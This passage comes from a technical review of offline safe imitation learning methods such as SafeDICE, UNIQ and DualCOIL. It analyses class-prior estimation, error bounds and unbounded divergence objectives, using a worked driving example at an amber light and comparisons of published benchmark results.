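Jang and colleagues argue that m should be very small because the good and bad policies behave differently. The policies' average costs in the SafeDICE experiments give a rough check. Good behaviour visits every pair at least m times as often as bad behaviour does, so its average cost must be at least m times as high. Ignoring discounting, m can therefore be no more than the ratio of the two costs, which is 0.15 in the two-legged walking task (56 against 378), 0.07 in the button-pressing task and 0.30 for a four-legged walker. The true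 m could be far smaller, since it depends only on the pair that good behaviour visits least often relative to bad behaviour. If the classifier is accurate, α̂ should exceed α by at most 0.15 · (1 − α) in the two-legged task, which is a tolerable bias.

Yao and colleagues propose reducing the bias by regrouping, which moves the few unlabelled examples that look most like the labelled class into that class. In the amber-light example, regrouping would move all the good drivers who drove on into the bad class, and the estimated share of bad drivers would improve from 0.583 to 0.55. The good class would then consist of braking and coasting, with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33. Driving on would still be missing, so the good class would be no better as a policy to imitate.

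### The published error bound

Jang and colleagues also bound the error in the recovered behaviour, measured by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If m is at most ε, the error is at most ε/(1 + ε).

The proof appears to contain a sign error. Since α̂ = α + (1 − α) · m, the denominator 1 − α̂ equals 1 − α − (1 − α) · m. The appendix has a plus sign before (1 − α) · m, so the proof divides by (1 − α)(1 + m) instead of (1 − α)(1 − m). The resulting values sum to (1 − m)/(1 + m), which is less than one whenever m is above zero, so they don't form a probability distribution.

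The correction below is a fresh calculation and not a published result. With the right sign, the recovered behaviour is

d̂_good = (d_good − m · d_bad) / (1 − m),

in which the true share α has cancelled out. Subtracting this from d_good gives m · (d_bad − d_good)/(1 − m), so

TV(d_good, d̂_good) = m/(1 − m) · TV(d_good, d_bad),

where TV is the total variation distance. Good and bad behaviour overlap by at least m, because good behaviour is at least m times as frequent as bad behaviour at every pair. The distance between them is therefore at most 1 − m, and the error is at most m.

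A case with two actions shows that the published bound can fail. If good drivers choose each action half the time and bad drivers always choose the first, then m is 0.5. SafeDICE recovers a policy that always chooses the second action, and its error is 0.5, above the published bound of 0.33. In the amber-light example, the error is 0.1, within both the published bound of 0.14 and the corrected one of 0.17.

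The slip barely affects Jang and colleagues' argument. Their main claim, that the error vanishes as ε approaches zero, still holds, and at ε = 0.05 the two bounds are 0.048 and 0.05. But the total error can be small even when a whole action is lost, because losing an action that good drivers use one time in a hundred adds only 0.01 to the distance.

### When the classifier is wrong

The analysis so far assumes exact densities. In practice, SafeDICE sets α̂ to the smallest value of 1/c − 1 across the unlabelled pairs, where c is the classifier's output. The estimate therefore depends only on the highest output in the unlabelled data. In the earlier driving example, where a fifth of the data was bad, the correct highest output was 0.83. If the classifier's highest output were 0.95 instead, α̂ would fall from about 0.2 to about 0.05.

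| Highest output of c | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 1.50 |

A single overconfident output can therefore push the estimate close to zero. The walking task had 2,000 unlabelled trajectories of about a thousand steps each, so one such mistake among roughly two million outputs would be enough. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 to one harmless lane change and is right about everything else. The lane change then gets a weight of zero, while running a red light gets 0.96 when it should get zero. The policy is then trained almost as if it were simply cloning all the unlabelled drivers, good and bad.

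An underconfident classifier causes the opposite problem. If its highest output is 0.6, SafeDICE will estimate that two-thirds of the data is bad. A network that has memorised the labelled trajectories may even give low outputs to all the unlabelled ones, and the estimated share can then exceed 1. The gradient penalty discourages memorising, but it also smooths the outputs, so its strength affects α̂. With SafeDICE, the engineer doesn't have to choose α directly, but α̂ still depends on how they train the classifier.

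The estimate seems to have worked in at least one task, the two-legged walker, where Jang and colleagues found that it performed better than nine fixed values of α from 0 to 0.8. It is unlikely to have collapsed to zero in those runs, because the results would then have matched those for α = 0. The comparison somewhat favours the estimate, though, because some of the fixed values produced negative weights that had to be clipped.

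Best bin estimation, a method from Garg and colleagues, is less vulnerable to single outputs. It sorts held-out examples by classifier output and groups all those above a threshold into a "top bin". The estimate is the fraction of unlabelled examples that fall in this bin divided by the fraction of labelled examples that do. If the bin contains 1 per cent of the bad drivers' steps and 0.2 per cent of the unlabelled steps, the estimate is 0.2, and one stray lane change hardly affects it.

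The method chooses the threshold that minimises an upper confidence limit on the ratio. A high threshold leaves few examples in the bin, so the estimate is noisy, and a low one includes more good driving, which biases the estimate upwards. Garg and colleagues also report that Ivanov's earlier classifier-based estimator often failed and returned zero.

SafeDICE could use the top bin instead of the minimum without changing its other steps. However, the statistical guarantee would be weaker than for ordinary classification, because it assumes independent examples. Successive steps of a journey are strongly related, so ten labelled trajectories with thousands of steps contain much less information than thousands of independent examples would. A better estimator also does not remove the bias at the amber light, where even a perfect classifier gives 0.583.

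### Drivers who are neither good nor bad

Even a perfect estimate of α would be of limited use if the drivers do not fall into two groups. *SafeMIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, describes the unlabelled data as a mixture of preferred and non-preferred trajectories. Their later paper, *OSIL*, rejects this split and assumes that safety varies by degrees.

Their unlabelled set contains every trajectory in a public collection that passed a reward threshold, whatever its cost. The 50 labelled bad trajectories were chosen at random from those that passed the same threshold and were in the top 30 per cent for cost.

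With such data, α has no true value, because nothing separates good drivers from bad ones. SafeDICE still produces an estimate, which measures how much of the unlabelled data could resemble the labelled behaviour. It then treats the rest as good, including trajectories that are only moderately unsafe.

The average costs in *OSIL* suggest how much this matters. Suppose SafeDICE removed exactly 30 per cent of the data, and the removed part had the same average cost as the labelled trajectories. In the button-pressing task, the average cost of the unlabelled data would fall from 85 to 49. In a swimming task, where the averages are 110 for the unlabelled data and 155 for the labelled trajectories, it would fall only to 91, so the policy would be imitating data with almost as high an average cost as before.

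The objection holds for real driving, but it may not explain why SafeDICE did no better than plain cloning in most of the *OSIL* tasks. Burnwal and colleagues list a gradient penalty of 10 for SafeDICE, a hundred times the value Jang and colleagues used, and this could have distorted α̂.

Their labelled trajectories were also part of the unlabelled set, which offers another explanation. In one navigation task, 50 of the 673 trajectories in the unlabelled set were also labelled. A classifier that memorised those 50 would give an α̂ of 50/673, or 0.07, whatever the real mix of behaviour. SafeDICE would then give those 50 a weight of zero and the other 623 equal weight, so it would clone the 623 before the flow constraint is applied. Knowing α̂ for those runs would help show whether this happened.

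OSIL does not need α because it learns a cost for each step, so it can treat a trajectory as slightly unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues compared the learned costs with the true ones. The model recovered the total cost of trajectories in three of the six tasks and only partly recovered it in the other three.

The company could also pay someone to judge some of the unlabelled recordings. If a reviewer watched 100 chosen at random and found 20 bad ones, the company could estimate α at between roughly 12 and 28 per cent. This works even when good and bad drivers overlap at every light, because the reviewer supplies information that the mixture lacks.

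*PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by attaching a confidence score between 0 and 1 to a small subset of the data. The score is the probability that a state-action pair comes from optimal behaviour, and a classifier predicts it for the rest. The final training objective uses only these scores, so the class prior no longer appears in it. However, PN-GAIL is not an offline method, because its policy learns by trial and error.

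### Pairs that compare bad with bad

Ranking methods do not need an estimate of α, but they assume that every unlabelled trajectory is better than every labelled bad one, and this assumption fails more often as α rises. If 80 per cent of the unlabelled trajectories are bad, 80 per cent of the training pairs compare two bad trajectories.

These false pairs do not reverse the ranking of good and bad drivers. If the network cannot tell the labelled bad drivers from the unlabelled ones, it learns nothing from comparing them, and the other 20 per cent of pairs still determine the order. But the network can greatly reduce its loss by telling them apart. With equal scores for everyone, its average loss is log 2, about 0.69 per pair. Learning the real difference between good and bad drivers can reduce this to 0.55 at best. To reduce it further, the network must memorise which bad drivers have labels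 and give the unlabelled ones higher scores. Four-fifths of the possible improvement therefore comes from learning to reward unlabelled bad drivers, whom the policy will then copy.

The damage is smaller when the labelled trajectories are the worst of a continuous range, as in *OSIL*. If "top 30 per cent" there means the costliest 30 per cent of trajectories, the assumed ranking, that a labelled trajectory costs more than an unlabelled one, is right for about 85 per cent of random pairs. If the trajectories instead form two distinct groups, good and bad, and 80 per cent of the unlabelled ones are bad, the ranking is right for about 60 per cent of pairs, because half of the comparisons between two bad trajectories come out right by chance.

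This difference may help to explain why the published comparisons disagree, since SafeDICE and OSIL each did best on data that suited its own assumptions. In the pole-balancing task of Jang and colleagues, where the data came from two distinct policies, ranking did worse than plain cloning, and SafeDICE had a lower average cost than either. On the graded data in *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues found that ranking did better than both SafeDICE and cloning but worse than OSIL.

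Wrong labels in the bad set also create false pairs. Burnwal and colleagues tested this in one navigation task by replacing 20 per cent of the labelled bad trajectories with ordinary unlabelled ones. OSIL still did better than the other methods, but its performance fell as they raised the proportion to 50 per cent.

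## Results as the unlabelled data gets worse

The driving company cannot choose how many bad drivers its unlabelled recordings contain, so it needs to know how quickly each method fails as the proportion of bad drivers rises. Hoang and colleagues measured this for UNIQ and five other methods in Safety Gym. UNIQ always had the lowest cost, but its lead shrank as the data got worse and nearly disappeared in one task.

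### Six methods on three mixtures

The four tasks combined two agents, a simple robot and a simulated car, with two objectives, reaching a goal and pressing buttons. The layout changed with every episode. The unlabelled data were the three mixtures described earlier, in which 1,600 unsafe trajectories make up 50, 80 or 94 per cent of the set. Hoang and colleagues trained every method with at least five random seeds and averaged the last 20 evaluations.

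They number the mixtures from 1 to 3, but their paper is inconsistent about the order. Level 1 has 100 safe trajectories in the main text but 1,600 in the appendix, where difficulty rises with the level. The results fit the appendix's numbering. In the car's goal task, the safe agent's cost averages 21 and the unsafe agent's 62, so an equal mixture averages 41 and the mixture with the largest share of unsafe data averages 59. Cloning the level 1 data gave a cost of 43, and cloning the level 3 data gave 56.

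Each cell below lists three average costs, for unlabelled data that is 50, 80 and 94 per cent bad. The last two rows do not depend on this percentage.

| Method | Robot, goal | Car, goal | Robot, buttons | Car, buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 42.7 / 48.8 / 51.0 | 43.4 / 52.0 / 56.2 | 92.9 / 118.7 / 130.9 | 132.3 / 191.4 / 223.7 |
| Inverse Q-learning, imitating all unlabelled data | 43.9 / 46.7 / 55.6 | 42.0 / 49.7 / 55.2 | 92.8 / 123.0 / 129.2 | 126.6 / 189.4 / 229.5 |
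| Inverse preference learning | 53.7 / 52.7 / 53.6 | 51.1 / 54.4 / 56.4 | 114.5 / 122.1 / 129.9 | 165.7 / 209.8 / 230.4 |
| DWBC, adapted | 33.0 / 45.8 / 50.2 | 30.5 / 47.4 / 55.3 | 61.5 / 113.2 / 131.5 | 101.0 / 178.0 / 220.9 |
| SafeDICE | 36.3 / 46.8 / 50.7 | 36.4 / 50.5 / 55.5 | 66.5 / 114.6 / 128.6 | 116.2 / 198.1 / 232.5 |
| UNIQ | 23.5 / 27.1 / 40.6 | 15.4 / 31.0 / 53.1 | 12.2 / 19.1 / 55.5 | 35.9 / 65.8 / 144.0 |
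| Cloning safe data only | 26.0 | 23.6 | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| Safety limit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

UNIQ met the safety limit in all four tasks when 50 per cent of the unlabelled data was bad, in one task at 80 per cent and in none at 94 per cent. No other method met the limit in any task with any of these mixtures. At 50 per cent, UNIQ had a lower cost than a policy cloned from safe data alone, but at 94 per cent its cost was between 1.6 and 2.5 times that policy's.

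UNIQ's lead over plain cloning shrank most in the car's goal task, where its cost was 65 per cent lower than cloning's at the best mixture but only 6 per cent lower at the worst. The gap at the worst mixture, about 3 points, is smaller than the spread Hoang and colleagues report for either figure. In the button tasks, UNIQ's cost at the worst mixture was still 58 and 36 per cent lower than cloning's, although its return was also considerably lower.

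SafeDICE lost its advantage earlier. When half the data was bad, its cost was 12 to 28 per cent below cloning's. When 80 per cent was bad, its cost was only 3 or 4 per cent below cloning's in three tasks and slightly above it in the fourth. DWBC had a lower cost than SafeDICE in eleven of the twelve comparisons, whereas Jang and colleagues found the opposite in their walking task. The two groups tested slightly different versions of DWBC, since Hoang and colleagues weighted each pair by 1/D − 1 and Jang and colleagues by 1 − D.

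Hoang and colleagues also compared UNIQ with SafeDICE on the SafeDICE data for two tasks, mixing 300 safe trajectories with 1,200 unsafe ones. UNIQ again had a lower cost, so its lead does not depend on their choice of data.

The worst runs are less reassuring. In the simple robot's goal task, with half the data bad, the worst tenth of UNIQ's runs averaged a cost of 101, compared with 90 for DWBC, although UNIQ's figure varied widely between seeds. For the simple robot's button task, the appendix lists the same worst-tenth costs at 80 and 94 per cent bad for four of the six methods, including UNIQ, even though UNIQ's average cost nearly tripled between those mixtures. This looks like a copying error, so those figures are best ignored.

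The 94 per cent figure also overstates how much dangerous behaviour the goal tasks contained, because it counts every trajectory from the unsafe agent, including those that stayed within the limit. In the car's goal task, the unsafe agent's trajectories averaged a cost of 62, while the labelled bad trajectories, which all broke the limit, averaged 91. If the labelled trajectories are typical of those that broke the limit, only 56 to 68 per cent of the unsafe agent's runs broke it. The same policy produced both the harmless and the harmful runs, so the difference between them was partly luck with the layout. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to recognise dangerous layouts instead of dangerous driving. By the same calculation, more than 90 per cent of the unsafe agent's runs in the button tasks broke the limit, which may be one reason UNIQ kept more of its lead there.

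### UNIQ's claim of independence

Hoang and colleagues write that, because of the density ratio, the outcome of UNIQ's training "is independent of the quality of the unlabeled policy". Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that it is less sensitive to that quality.

The table contradicts the strong claim. From the best mixture to the worst, UNIQ's cost grew by a factor of 3.4 in the car's goal task and 4.5 in the simple robot's button task. The weaker claim has mixed support. SafeDICE's cost at most doubled in any task, but it started closer to the unsafe agent's cost, so it had less room to rise. In absolute terms, UNIQ's cost rose more than SafeDICE's in the goal tasks and less in the button tasks.

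Hoang and colleagues describe the training as "unbiased" in the abstract of *No Experts, No Problem*. That description fits the density-ratio step, which works for any mixture if the ratio is exact. The mixture can still affect the policy through the penalty ψ and the final cloning step.

To see the effect of the penalty, take a simple quadratic one, ψ(r) = r²/2. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to the reward to zero gives

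r(s, a) = (d_π(s, a) − d_bad(s, a)) / d_unlabelled(s, a),

where d_π is the stationary distribution of the policy that Q defines. The reward therefore changes with the mixture even when the data are unlimited and the density ratio is exact. This does not explain the rising costs, however. When a good action becomes rarer in the recordings, the denominator shrinks and the reward for that action goes up.

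The final cloning step is a likelier cause. Let μ(a|s) be the fraction of unlabelled recordings in state s that take action a, and w(s, a) the weight of that action. Weighted cloning chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ μ(a|s) · w(s, a) · log π(a|s), summed over actions.

The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. A small increase in π(a|s) raises the sum at a rate of μ(a|s) · w(s, a) / π(a|s). At the maximum this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would raise the sum. It follows that

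π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · w(s, a) / Σ μ(b|s) · w(s, b), with the sum running over all actions b.

An action's probability is proportional to its frequency in the data times its weight.

Hoang and colleagues state that cloning with UNIQ's weights, exp(Q − V), recovers the policy proportional to exp(Q) alone. That is true only if every action is equally common in the recordings of a given state. The practical algorithm samples actions as often as the drivers took them, so the cloned policy also depends on those frequencies. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, by the same three researchers and a fourth, includes the frequency when deriving the result of a very similar cloning step.

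Suppose a state offers one good action and one bad one, the good action has five times the weight, and each driver takes the action that matches their type. The policy then takes the good action 83 per cent of the time when half the drivers are bad, but only 24 per cent at the worst mixture. The last two columns compare this with the car's goal task.

| Good and bad trajectories | Probability of the good action | Estimated cost | UNIQ's measured cost |
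|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 and 1,600 | 83% | 30 | 15.4 |
| 400 and 1,600 | 56% | 41 | 31.0 |
| 100 and 1,600 | 24% | 53 | 53.1 |

The estimated costs come from a rough calculation and are not published results. The calculation assumes that cost falls linearly from 61.9 (the unsafe agent's average) to 23.6 (the cost of cloning only safe data) as the good action becomes more likely. For plain cloning, which uses equal weights, it gives costs of 43, 54 and 60. The measured costs were 43, 52 and 56, so the approximation is reasonable.

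A constant five-to-one weight matches UNIQ's cost on the worst mixture but predicts too high a cost on the others. Matching its cost at 80 per cent bad data would take a weight of about seventeen to one. No weight could match its cost at 50 per cent, which is below the bottom of the line. The frequencies probably account for part of the decline, and the weights probably also separate good from bad less sharply as the data get worse. Hoang and colleagues tested neither explanation.

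The density ratio cannot exceed 1/α, which may explain why the weights would get worse. For an action that only bad drivers take, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.06 as the bad share rises from 50 to 94 per cent. The ideal classifier output for that action falls from 0.67 to 0.515, while the ideal output for an action that everyone takes equally often stays at 0.5. With 94 per cent bad data, the classifier has to tell running a red light from driving through a green one by a difference of 0.015, which a network trained on limited data can easily miss.

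SafeDICE is especially vulnerable because it estimates α from the single highest output. If that output is 0.6 when it should be 0.515, the estimate falls from 94 to 67 per cent. In the two-action example, before the flow constraint applies, SafeDICE would then take the good action about 18 per cent of the time. With a correct estimate it would always take the good action, while plain cloning would take it 6 per cent of the time.

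The share of bad demonstrations in each state matters more than the share in the whole data set, and can be higher. One bad choice makes another more likely because it can lead to a state where most demonstrations are bad. Suppose the policy speeds up towards a junction as the bad drivers did. Few careful drivers approached at that speed, so nearly all the recordings of that situation show bad driving, and a five-to-one weight in favour of good driving will not help much.

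The experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of good data from that of its amount, because the number of safe trajectories fell from 1,600 to 100 while the number of unsafe ones stayed the same. Training on 100 safe and 100 unsafe trajectories would help to distinguish the two effects. Costs should be close to those for the large equal mixture if the main problem is the low share of safe trajectories, and should stay high if it is their small number.

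UNIQ can still work when most of the unlabelled data is bad. In the two simulated running tasks, where 80 per cent of the unlabelled trajectories were unsafe, its average costs were 0 and 13, compared with 554 and 464 for SafeDICE and 627 and 624 for the unsafe agents. Weighting safe trajectories five to one over unsafe ones would have given a cost of about 286 in the first task, so UNIQ's weights must have separated the two far more sharply. The safety limit in these tasks applies to speed, and an unsafe runner is probably too fast for much of the episode, which gives the classifier many steps to learn from. By contrast, a car that clips a hazard may differ from a careful one for only a few steps.

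### Adding one good demonstration

UNIQ and SafeDICE are designed to identify the good behaviour in the mixture without being given an example of it, whereas DualCOIL is given one. Hoang and colleagues tested DualCOIL on 18 data sets in the 2025 version of that work.

Eight of the data sets are the walking and running ones already described, with 10 bad trajectories and 30 hidden expert ones. Another eight involve a robot hand that handles a pen, a hammer, a door or a ball, with 25 bad trajectories and 100 hidden expert ones. The last two involve kitchen chores, with 25 bad trajectories and only one complete demonstration in the unlabelled data. Hoang and colleagues use a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100.

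| Method | Labelled data used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DualCOIL | Good and bad | 94.1 |
| DualCOIL without bad data (λ = 0) | Good | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| ILID | Good | 32.4 |
| Cloning the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good | 21.2 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted to both labels | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| Cloning the good trajectory only | Good | 2.9 |

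ReCOIL, ILID and SMODICE are earlier methods for imitating a few experts with the help of unlabelled data. Every method in the table except the last also trained on the unlabelled set.

Comparing the two versions of DualCOIL gives the most direct measure of what bad labels contribute. Adding these labels raised the average score by about 15 points and improved the score in all 18 data sets, though often by less than the variation between runs. The largest gain was in one of the ball-moving data sets, where the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. In one of the door-opening data sets, it rose only from 104.7 to 105.0.

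The comparison may somewhat overstate how much the bad labels help. Hoang and colleagues list a different push weight λ for each data set, from 0.2 to 0.8. If they picked each value by its test score, the full method had several chances to score well, while the version without bad data had only one. The driving company could not choose λ by test score without putting several candidate policies on the road.

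Other methods did worse with labelled bad demonstrations than cloning did without them. SafeDICE was not designed to use labelled good demonstrations and received none, so its low score does not show that it uses the same information less effectively than DualCOIL. It can fairly be compared with cloning the unlabelled data, and which method did better depended on the data set. SafeDICE scored 41.1 to cloning's 4.9 on one hopping data set, but −2.6 to cloning's 30.9 with a four-legged runner and random bad data.

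The kitchen tasks show how bad labels can do harm even when a method uses them correctly. The "bad" trajectories came from partly successful attempts, and cloning the unlabelled data scored 45.5 and 42.1. Subtracting that behaviour perfectly would leave one complete demonstration. SafeDICE scored 2.8 and 1.5, close to the 2.5 and 2.2 from cloning a single good trajectory. It may have subtracted the behaviour correctly and had almost nothing left to learn from, but no one has checked this.

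The adapted DWBC had all three kinds of data and still averaged only 9.2. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a naive adaptation can harm learning, but the low score may come from how they weight the good demonstrations. They train one classifier for good behaviour and another for bad, then subtract the second output from the first to get c. The weight includes a term that divides by c · (1 − c), so it becomes very large when the two classifiers nearly agree and c is close to zero. The term also changes sign with c, so training can push the policy strongly away from a good demonstration. Unless the code limits these values, the score is weak evidence about how useful bad labels are.

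DualCOIL's results also depend on the mixture. Hoang and colleagues varied the number of expert trajectories in the unlabelled data and write that the data's quality influences every method, which seems to conflict with the claim that UNIQ is independent of it. DualCOIL came close to expert performance in seven of the eight tasks they tested, and it needed fewer expert trajectories in the unlabelled data than the other methods. But an expert is probably easier to identify among random movements than a careful driver is among skilled but reckless ones.

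### Deleting recordings instead of weighting them

If bad recordings keep any weight, enough of them can outweigh the good ones. Deleting them is a form of weighted cloning that sets their weight to zero, so their number no longer matters. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites evidence from RoboMimic, an earlier study of robot learning, that removing the worst demonstrations from a set collected from several people can greatly improve the policy.

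A filter would have to be very accurate to leave mostly good data from the worst UNIQ mixture. If it deleted 90 per cent of the 1,600 bad trajectories and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the 100 good ones, 160 bad and 90 good trajectories would remain, so only 36 per cent would be good. The same filter would leave data that were 90 per cent good if the mixture started with equal numbers of good and bad trajectories. To reach 85 per cent from the worst mixture, it would have to delete 99 per cent of the bad trajectories.

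Some filters need no labels. *SynIL* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) selects demonstrations by how smooth the movements are, and reports better results from the smooth ones than from the full set. This suits a robot arm whose operators have shaky hands, but the driving company could not rely on it, because smooth driving can still include running a red light.

*SynIL* also argues that deleting bad trajectories wastes information. They still show how the world responds to actions, and removing whole trajectories discards their good parts too. For example, the driver who ran the light also showed how far the car travels after braking and how it handles in a bend.

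A method can keep that information without copying the driver if it learns the consequences of actions from every recording but clones only some of the recordings. Hoang and colleagues point to ILID, which keeps the transitions that connect to good demonstrations and discards the rest. They acknowledge that DualCOIL, which clones from all the recordings, may give high weights to poor transitions. With a single good trajectory, DualCOIL did far better than ILID, even when DualCOIL had no bad data. In the running and walking tasks, ILID could overtake that version of DualCOIL with enough good demonstrations.

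## Objectives that push away without limit

A policy can overcorrect even when the company knows exactly how often each kind of driver takes each action. This happens when training rewards the policy for behaving differently from the bad drivers and the measure of difference has no maximum.

Jang and colleagues considered the most direct objective of this kind before settling on SafeDICE. It keeps the policy close to the unlabelled data and rewards its KL divergence from the bad behaviour:

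min over d: KL(d‖d_unlabelled) − λ · KL(d‖d_bad).

(They put the weight on the first term; dividing by it gives this form.) They rejected the objective because the KL divergence has no upper bound, so the second term can grow without limit and make training very unstable.

For a policy that always takes the same action in a single state, KL(d‖d_bad) is log(1/p), where p is the probability that a bad driver takes that action. The score is 0.5 if bad drivers take the action 60 per cent of the time, 2.3 if they take it 10 per cent of the time, 6.9 if they take it one time in a thousand and 13.8 if they take it one time in a million. The action that bad drivers take least often therefore scores highest, even if it is foolish.

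### Four actions at an amber light

Suppose drivers approaching an amber light can also make an emergency stop. Bad drivers brake 10 per cent of the time, coast 30 per cent, drive on 59.9 per cent and make an emergency stop 0.1 per cent. In the unlabelled data the figures are 35, 30, 34 and 1 per cent. If half of the unlabelled drivers are bad, good drivers must brake 60 per cent of the time, coast 30 per cent, drive on 8.1 per cent and make an emergency stop 1.9 per cent.

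With only one state, the stationary distribution is simply the policy's action probabilities. Write U(a) and N(a) for the probabilities of action a in the unlabelled and bad data. The objective becomes

(1 − λ) · Σ π(a) · log π(a) − Σ π(a) · [log U(a) − λ · log N(a)].

Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to one, gives

π(a) ∝ (U(a) / N(a)^λ)^(1/(1−λ)) for λ below 1.

| λ | Brake | Coast | Drive on | Emergency stop |
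|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 67.4% | 16.5% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 71.9% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.8 | 34.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At λ = 0.5 the policy looks reasonable. It drives on about a third as often as the unlabelled drivers and usually brakes, although it makes emergency stops nearly three times as often as good drivers. Above λ = 0.77 the emergency stop becomes its most common action. At λ = 1 the optimal policy under the objective is to slam on the brakes at every amber light, which is dangerous for anyone behind the car.

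The emergency stop scores highest because it is ten times as common in the unlabelled data as among bad drivers, while braking is only 3.5 times as common. At λ = 1 the score depends only on this ratio, so it no longer matters that hardly anyone makes an emergency stop.

The result also depends on how often bad drivers make emergency stops, which the company cannot measure well. If they did so once in 10,000 amber lights instead of once in 1,000, the policy at λ = 0.5 would make emergency stops 37 per cent of the time. At once in 100,000, that would rise to 85 per cent. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recorded amber lights would include no emergency stops.

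### What convexity guarantees

DualCOIL's objective, which is convex up to λ = 1, has the same structure, but with the good demonstrations in place of the unlabelled data. Hoang and colleagues point out that at λ = 1 the problem becomes ordinary offline reinforcement learning with Ψ as the reward. No term in the objective then favours a mixture of actions, so in a single state the policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward.

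When λ is above 1, the objective curves the other way, and each of the four policies that always take one action, including always driving on, becomes a local minimum. A very small move away from always driving on makes the objective worse, so training could get stuck in the behaviour it was meant to remove. Hoang and colleagues limit their method to λ ≤ 1 and leave higher values to future work.

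Convexity rules out misleading local minima, but a convex function can still decrease without limit, as a sloping straight line does. If no bad driver ever made an emergency stop, any policy that sometimes made one would have infinite divergence from the bad drivers' behaviour, and the objective would be minus infinity for every λ above zero. In practice the classifier never outputs exactly zero, which prevents this, but the policy then depends on how close to zero the output gets. A hundredfold drop in an action's estimated ratio of bad to unlabelled density multiplies DualCOIL's weight for that action by 100 at λ = 0.5 and by 100 million at λ = 0.8.

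Continuous actions such as choosing a speed show another problem. Suppose unlabelled drivers approach a junction at an average of 55 km/h and bad drivers at 60, and both sets of speeds follow bell curves with the same spread. The best policy under the direct objective is another bell curve with that spread, and its average speed is

55 − 5 · λ/(1 − λ).

This gives 50 km/h at λ = 0.5, 35 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. At 0.95 it gives −40, so the car would reverse away from the junction at 40 km/h. The objective is convex and has exactly one solution at each of these values. If the unlabelled speeds vary more than the bad ones, a solution may not exist. With standard deviations of 7 and 5 respectively, the objective has no minimum once λ exceeds 0.51.

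Jang and colleagues were therefore right that the direct objective is dangerous, but at a low λ it can give sensible results if the bad data cover all the actions. Anchoring to good demonstrations, as DualCOIL does, doesn't solve the problem. With the good drivers' exact probabilities in place of the unlabelled ones, the policy at λ = 0.8 makes an emergency stop 76 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent, because good drivers make such stops 19 times as often as bad ones.

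Hoang and colleagues found that λ had a noticeable effect on DualCOIL, but that the method worked well over a broad range of values. This may be because the bad demonstrations in their walking and running tasks were incompetent rather than reckless. Such recordings mostly lack competent movement, so moving towards what is missing usually helps. Recordings of skilled but reckless drivers would be a harder test, because they lack both careful driving and useless manoeuvres.

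### Safeguards and their costs

An anchor to the unlabelled data also pulls the policy towards the bad drivers in it, and this pull grows with their share of the data. In the worst UNIQ mixture, the same objective at λ = 0.5 produces a policy that drives through 53 per cent of amber lights. Raising λ to 0.9 reduces this to 11 per cent, but the policy then makes an emergency stop 41 per cent of the time.

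Another option is to replace the KL divergence in the second term with a bounded distance, such as total variation, which never exceeds 1. With total variation, no action's probability could rise by more than a factor of e^λ, so at λ = 1 the policy would make emergency stops at most 2.7 per cent of the time. However, Hoang and colleagues warn that the objective may not be convex with divergences other than KL. With total variation at λ = 1, the amber-light objective has two local minima, one where the policy coasts 38 per cent of the time and another where it coasts 19 per cent. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

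UNIQ instead uses its penalty ψ to limit the size of the reward. The 2024 preprint by Hoang and colleagues gives this penalty as ψ(t) = t − t², which would have the opposite effect, because training minimises the objective and −t² falls without limit as rewards grow. For instance, adding the same large number to every value of Q raises every reward but leaves the policy unchanged. The effects on the objective's other two terms cancel, so the penalty can lower the total without limit.

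The formula t − t² is probably a misprint, because it is concave and the preprint's theory assumes that ψ is convex. It may have come from an objective that maximised it, where it would limit rewards. When deriving the formula for the policy, the preprint also assumes that ψ never decreases. Such a penalty would not limit how negative the reward for bad behaviour could become.

A quadratic penalty such as r²/2 does keep rewards finite. Averaged over the unlabelled data, it makes UNIQ's distance from the bad drivers equal to

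½ · Σ (π(a) − N(a))² / U(a).

A policy that always brakes at the amber light then has a distance of 1.8, and one that always makes an emergency stop has a distance of 50.6. The penalty prevents infinite rewards, but the rare action still scores far higher than the sensible one. UNIQ's policies did not collapse this badly in Safety Gym. In the simple robot's goal task, for example, they had returns of 20.7 to 26.4, compared with about 27 for plain cloning. The one-state example may exaggerate the danger for a neural network, because a network has to give similar rewards to similar actions.

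DualCOIL adds the penalty t²/2 to its training loss. Without it, the loss is linear in Q when the state values are held fixed, so training could raise Q without limit on the recorded pairs. The penalty makes the best reward for each pair exp(Ψ/(1 − λ)). At the amber light with λ = 0.5, this reward is about 10 for braking and 36 for an emergency stop.

Subtraction, the approach in SafeDICE, limits rare actions more firmly, because it can multiply an action's frequency by at most 1/(1 − α), however rare the action is among bad drivers. When half of the data is bad, emergency stops can rise from 1 per cent to no more than 2 per cent. However, SafeDICE's estimate of α is biased upward, which again cuts the frequency of driving on to zero. The limit also rises with the share of bad data, reaching a factor of 17 for the worst UNIQ mixture.

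The limit applies to SafeDICE's weights before the flow constraint is applied. The final weights contain an exponential of learned state values, and Jang and colleagues found the original objective numerically unstable. Their code uses an equivalent objective that takes the logarithm of the average exponential, and divides the cloning weights by their average.

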